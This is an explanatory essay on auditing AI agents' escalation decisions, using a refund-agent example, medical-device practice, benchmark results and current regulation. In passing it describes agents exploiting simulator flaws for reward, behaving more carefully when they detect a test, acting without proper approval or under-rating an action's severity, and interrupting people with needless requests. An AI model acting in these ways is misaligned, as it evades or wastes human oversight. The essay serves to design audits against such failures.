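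These gaps matter more in training than in testing. A finished controller may run into a flaw in the simulator by chance, but reinforcement learning searches for anything that earns reward, including flaws. If simulated users never get annoyed, for instance, an agent may learn to pester people. Fixed limits on what the agent can do are one protection. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) applies such limits to an insulin controller trained by reinforcement learning, which its developers tested on 20 simulated patients. For an agent, a sandbox and permission rules could set these limits.

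After simulation, insulin systems moved into ordinary life in stages. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* describes small hospital studies, then studies in hotels and camps, then two weeks at home, and finally trials of up to six months. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* (Kovatchev, 2018) describes a plan to expand the devices' authority in steps as well, from preventing low glucose to keeping glucose within a range and then to aiming for a specific target, with full automation as the goal.

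An agent could similarly start with simulated users, move on to copies of real projects, and then do real work, at first taking only reversible actions and later irreversible ones. Data from the early hospital studies helped researchers improve their models and plan the next stage. Records of how real users answer an agent's questions could likewise improve the simulated users.

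## Auditing an agent's escalation decisions

Makers of closed-loop devices have to show that their devices start and stop safely, cope with faults and let users take over. A company that deploys an AI agent could test the agent's escalation decisions in the same order. The middle column of the table below lists established practice for devices, taken from the FDA guidance. The right-hand column is an original proposal for agents, although researchers have already tried parts of it.

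| Step | What device makers do | Proposed equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting and stopping | Define what the device must know to begin and what it reports when it ends | Write both lists for the agent and test that it follows them |
| Faults | Test with noisy or missing data, failed parts and worst-case settings | Remove or corrupt information the agent needs |
| Errors | Compare the device's response with a specification | Count missed and needless escalations, and weigh them by cost |
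| Takeover | Check that users can respond and do what the device requires of them | Hand over tasks without warning and time the response |
| After release | Log mode switches and interventions, and check again when a supplier changes a part | Review samples of decisions, and repeat the tests when the model changes |

### Starting and stopping

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop. Before it starts, it might need the order record, the current refund policy, a spending limit and the name of a person on duty. When it stops, it should report which refunds it has paid, which are pending and why it stopped. An auditor can test the starting conditions by removing one item at a time and checking whether the agent starts anyway.

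The FDA also advises device makers to identify where their device's method differs from ordinary care, for example when clinicians assess the whole patient but the device relies on a single measurement. Similarly, a refund clerk may remember that a customer phoned yesterday, while an agent doing the same job has only the order. The agent can be confidently wrong wherever it has less information than the clerk, so the auditor should write test cases for those gaps.

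A request for approval is useful only if the answer controls what happens next. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a scenario in which a spacecraft controller rejects a command and the software sends it anyway. In another, an officer approves two cancellations, but the agent carries out only one, then asks for approval again while the other action stays active. The paper reports 3,300 approval episodes, run partly to distinguish failures in the software that schedules an agent's steps from steps the model left out. An auditor who only counted requests would conclude that the agents in both scenarios had asked properly, so it is safer to compare each answer with the final state of the records.

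### Faults and missing information

Device makers can connect the real device to a simulated patient, which exposes delays and hardware limits that a pure simulation might miss. An auditor could similarly run the finished agent, with its usual tools and permission settings, on a copy of the shop's systems and then introduce faults.

| Fault | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The order record is missing | Ask for it |
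| Two policies give different refund limits | Ask which one applies |
| The database returns last week's data | Notice the date and try again |
| The payment system doesn't confirm a refund | Check whether the payment went through before repeating it |
| The supervisor doesn't answer | Hold that refund and work on others |

The agent can handle the old data and the missing confirmation itself, at least at first, so an agent that escalated every fault would fail part of the test. Each faulty case also needs a nearly identical one without the fault, to show whether the agent escalates because of the fault or escalates every case of that kind.

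The benchmark HiL-Bench already uses a version of this method. Trinh and colleagues gave each model the same tasks, first with all the information and then with gaps it could fill only by asking. Comparing the results separates poor judgement about when to ask from a lack of ability to do the tasks. The table shows results on database tasks for four leading models of early 2026. A task counts as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

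| Model | Solved with all the information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

GPT-5.4 left most of the gaps unresolved, while Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved far more but wasted nearly two-thirds of its questions. A company would need a different remedy for each problem. Results also varied with the kind of work. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved only 34.6% of the gaps, and 26.3% of its questions were relevant. Newer models may do much better, but a good score on one kind of work would still be weak evidence of how well a model does on another.

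### Weighing both kinds of error

Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 need a person.

| | Needed a person | Didn't need a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asked | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Agent acted | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The agent escalates 90% of the cases that need a person, and 45 of its 140 escalations (32%) are warranted. Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge it, because an agent that never escalated would score higher (95% versus 90%) while missing every case that needs a person.

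Comparing total penalties is more useful. If a missed escalation carries a penalty of 20 and a request carries a penalty of 1, the agent's total is 5 × 20 + 140 = 240. Never asking would give a total of 50 × 20 = 1,000, and so would always asking.

How the agent compares with the alternatives depends on R, the number of requests that would be as bad as one missed escalation. The agent's total is 5R + 140, compared with 50R for never asking and 1,000 for always asking. The table also includes a more cautious agent that catches 49 of the 50 cases but makes 351 needless requests, for a total of R + 400.

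| Cost of a miss (R) | This agent | More cautious agent | Never ask | Always ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 402 | 100 | 1,000 | Never ask |
| 5 | 165 | 405 | 250 | 1,000 | This agent |
| 20 | 240 | 420 | 1,000 | 1,000 | This agent |
| 100 | 640 | 500 | 5,000 | 1,000 | More cautious agent |
| 1,000 | 5,140 | 1,400 | 50,000 | 1,000 | Always ask |

The original agent is the best choice when one miss is as bad as about 3 to 65 requests. The more cautious agent is best from about 65 to 600, and above 600, asking every time is best.

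A score that ignores costs can't reflect this. Ask-F1, the HiL-Bench measure that combines the share of gaps found with the share of questions that were useful, would give the original agent 47% and the cautious one 22%, whatever a miss costs. An auditor should therefore publish the four counts so that each company can apply its own costs. If some misses are much worse than others, separate counts for small and large refunds would be better still.

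### How many cases are enough

Five misses in 50 cases are too few to measure the miss rate well. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. If a miss is weighted at 20, the total in the example would be between about 180 and 350, still far below the 1,000 for asking every time, so the conclusion holds. If a miss is weighted at 100, the total would be between about 310 and 1,220, and we can't tell from the test whether the agent is better than asking every time.

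An agent that escalates all 300 warranted cases in a test could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. If its true miss rate were 1%, its chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

| Warranted cases, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% miss rate may be too high, since an agent that faced 50 such decisions a day would miss about one every two days. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, and 300 versions of the same missing record would reveal little about other faults. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used 250 scenarios for most conditions and 50 for conditions with more reasoning. Samples of that size can reveal large differences between models but can't rule out rare misses.

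If only 5% of decisions need a person, an auditor would have to examine about 6,000 decisions from normal use to find 300 warranted cases. Planting warranted cases is quicker, but it inflates the share of the agent's requests that are warranted. In a test with 300 warranted and 300 ordinary cases, the refund agent would make 270 warranted requests and 30 needless ones, so 90% of its requests would be warranted, compared with 32% in normal use. The auditor has to recalculate that share using the proportion of warranted cases in real work.

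### Who decides that an escalation was warranted

All of these counts depend on someone's judgement that a decision needed a person. Judging by outcomes is easiest, but it confuses bad decisions with bad luck. Suppose the escalation threshold is 95% and the agent makes 1,000 decisions that are each 97% likely to be right. It should act on all of them, and about 30 will go wrong. A reviewer who sees those 30 failures will probably label them missed escalations because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. The reviewer may also overlook a reckless guess that happened to succeed.

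To reduce bias, reviewers should see only what the agent knew or could have looked up at the time. The auditor should hide both the result and the agent's choice from them. At least two people should label each case separately, but high agreement proves little when few cases warrant escalation. Two reviewers who each flagged a random 5% of cases for escalation would still agree on about 90% of all cases.

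Small labelling errors can badly distort an agent's measured catch rate. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 2% of the 950 ordinary refunds as needing a person. That adds 19 cases to the 50 real ones, and the agent will have acted on about 17 of those 19. Its measured catch rate falls from 90% to 68%, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

Trinh and colleagues avoid judging in hindsight by deciding which questions are warranted before any model attempts the task. Each planted gap has to meet seven criteria, such as being realistic and having a single clear answer. Human reviewers then check each task in five or six independent rounds. This method works well for missing facts, but many real escalations involve questions with no single clear answer, such as whether to believe a customer who says a parcel never arrived.

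An audit could use planted cases to test for clear faults and a panel to judge real decisions, with disputed cases counted separately. The panel should include people who answer the agent's requests and people who deal with its mistakes. The agent's developer should not do all the labelling, because it has an interest in finding few misses.

### Agents that behave differently when tested

An agent may be more careful if it can tell it is being tested, perhaps because the company has an obviously invented name or the task has one conspicuous gap. Its measured miss rate would then be lower than its miss rate in real use.

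An auditor can compare how often the agent escalates in tests and in real work. If it escalates 14% of 1,000 test cases and 9% of 1,000 real ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the real cases may have been easier. The auditor can check this by replaying the real cases in the test environment. If the agent now escalates 14% of those too, the setting is probably affecting its behaviour.

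The auditor can also put a few test cases into the agent's ordinary work, such as a fictitious order whose refund can't be paid. These are harder for the agent to recognise as tests, provided they look like the orders around them. The shop's managers would have to approve the method, and the auditor would need a way to remove the fictitious orders from the accounts.

### Testing whether people can take over

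A takeover test should begin after a long period of routine work, because a supervisor is least likely to be paying attention then. The auditor stops the agent partway through a task and measures how long the usual supervisor takes to understand the situation and finish the work correctly. A survey afterwards can check for complacency, as the FDA recommends for device tests.

The slowest responses matter more than the average. Suppose refunds go out in a batch at 5 p.m. and the agent hands over to a supervisor at 4:40. If half of the supervisors are ready within eight minutes but one in ten needs more than half an hour, about one batch in ten will go out unchecked. The company could make the agent hand over earlier, or have the payment system hold the batch until someone confirms it.

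The auditor should also check whether the answers are right. The total of 240 in the worked example assumes that people correct every problem the agent brings to them. If they correct only a share v of the 45 warranted cases, the total becomes

140 + 20 × (50 − 45v) = 1,140 − 900v.

When v is 0.9, the total is 330. If reviewers did no better than Claude Code's paid testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the total would be about 1,018, which is slightly worse than if the agent never asked. An audit that tested only the agent would miss this difference because the agent's decisions are the same in both cases.

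### Logs, monitoring and re-testing

Recent work on agents largely agrees that logs should record people's decisions as well as the agent's. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes "decision journals" that include approvals, overrides and corrections. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), a dashboard that records prompts and tool names but leaves out approvals can fail an audit.

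*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building logs that capture an agent's inputs, tool use, results and reasoning, including plans it rejected. The companies that deploy the agent are responsible for adapting the logs to their own setting and protecting them from tampering. Rejected plans can show that the agent considered escalating and decided against it. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its choice.

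Missed escalations don't appear in a log of the agent's requests, so an auditor also has to review a sample of the decisions the agent made without asking. In the refund example, only five of those 860 decisions should have been escalated, so a random sample of 100 would have a 54% chance of containing none of them. The auditor can find more by sampling large or irreversible refunds more heavily, then adjusting the estimated miss rate to account for the uneven sampling.

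The share of decisions that the agent escalates is easy to track. If it falls from 14% to 10% over 1,000 decisions, something has probably changed. A steady share is less informative, because the agent could be escalating different cases at the same rate.

Like a device maker, the company should test again when a supplier changes a part, and for many agents the most important part is the language model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found very different escalation thresholds even within model families, and they recommend measuring a model's escalation behaviour before deployment. They compared different models, not successive versions of one, so their results support re-testing after an update only by inference. Still, the test costs less than discovering the change through a series of bad refunds.

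The company should keep using the old version of the agent until the new one has passed the same cases. Comparing the two versions case by case is more informative than comparing total scores. Both might miss five of 300 cases, but if the new version misses five different ones, it has new weaknesses that don't show in the totals. Some of the cases should stay secret so that developers can't train the model on them. Changing the agent's instructions, tools or permission settings can also alter when it escalates, so the company should run at least a shorter test after any such change.

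### What current rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so Article 14 would cover many agents that approve loans. It wouldn't normally cover agents that write software or pay refunds.

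These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October. Companies that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules, but none yet exists for human oversight. Raposo, a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment only provided more time.

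Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The companies agreed on dates in December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

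| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | US accord: form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | US accord: have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |
| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act: rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit assessment |
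| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act: rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

None of these rules directly covers how well an agent escalates. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but it doesn't require an agent to recognise when it needs help, and it sets no limit on missed or needless requests. A regulator might argue that nobody can effectively oversee an agent that almost never asks for help, but the article sets no minimum for how often it must ask.

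A company can also appear to comply without showing that its agent escalates the right cases. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes an agent that handles reversible lookups alone, needs an analyst's countersignature for medium-impact actions, and needs a named person's approval and a written reason for the most serious ones. Its designers say these levels map directly to Article 14. But the agent itself assigns each action to a level, so if it underestimates an action's severity, it may proceed without asking anyone. An auditor would have to test these assignments, and the design helps by recording the reason for each one.

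The US accord overlaps with escalation only in its aim that internal controls should keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An agent would violate that aim if it entered a system without the permission it should have requested, but probably not if it paid the wrong refund or interrupted its supervisor 95 times unnecessarily. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Stan notes that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. But the companies still have until the end of January to settle their minimum standards, which could include a limit on missed escalations for the auditors to check.
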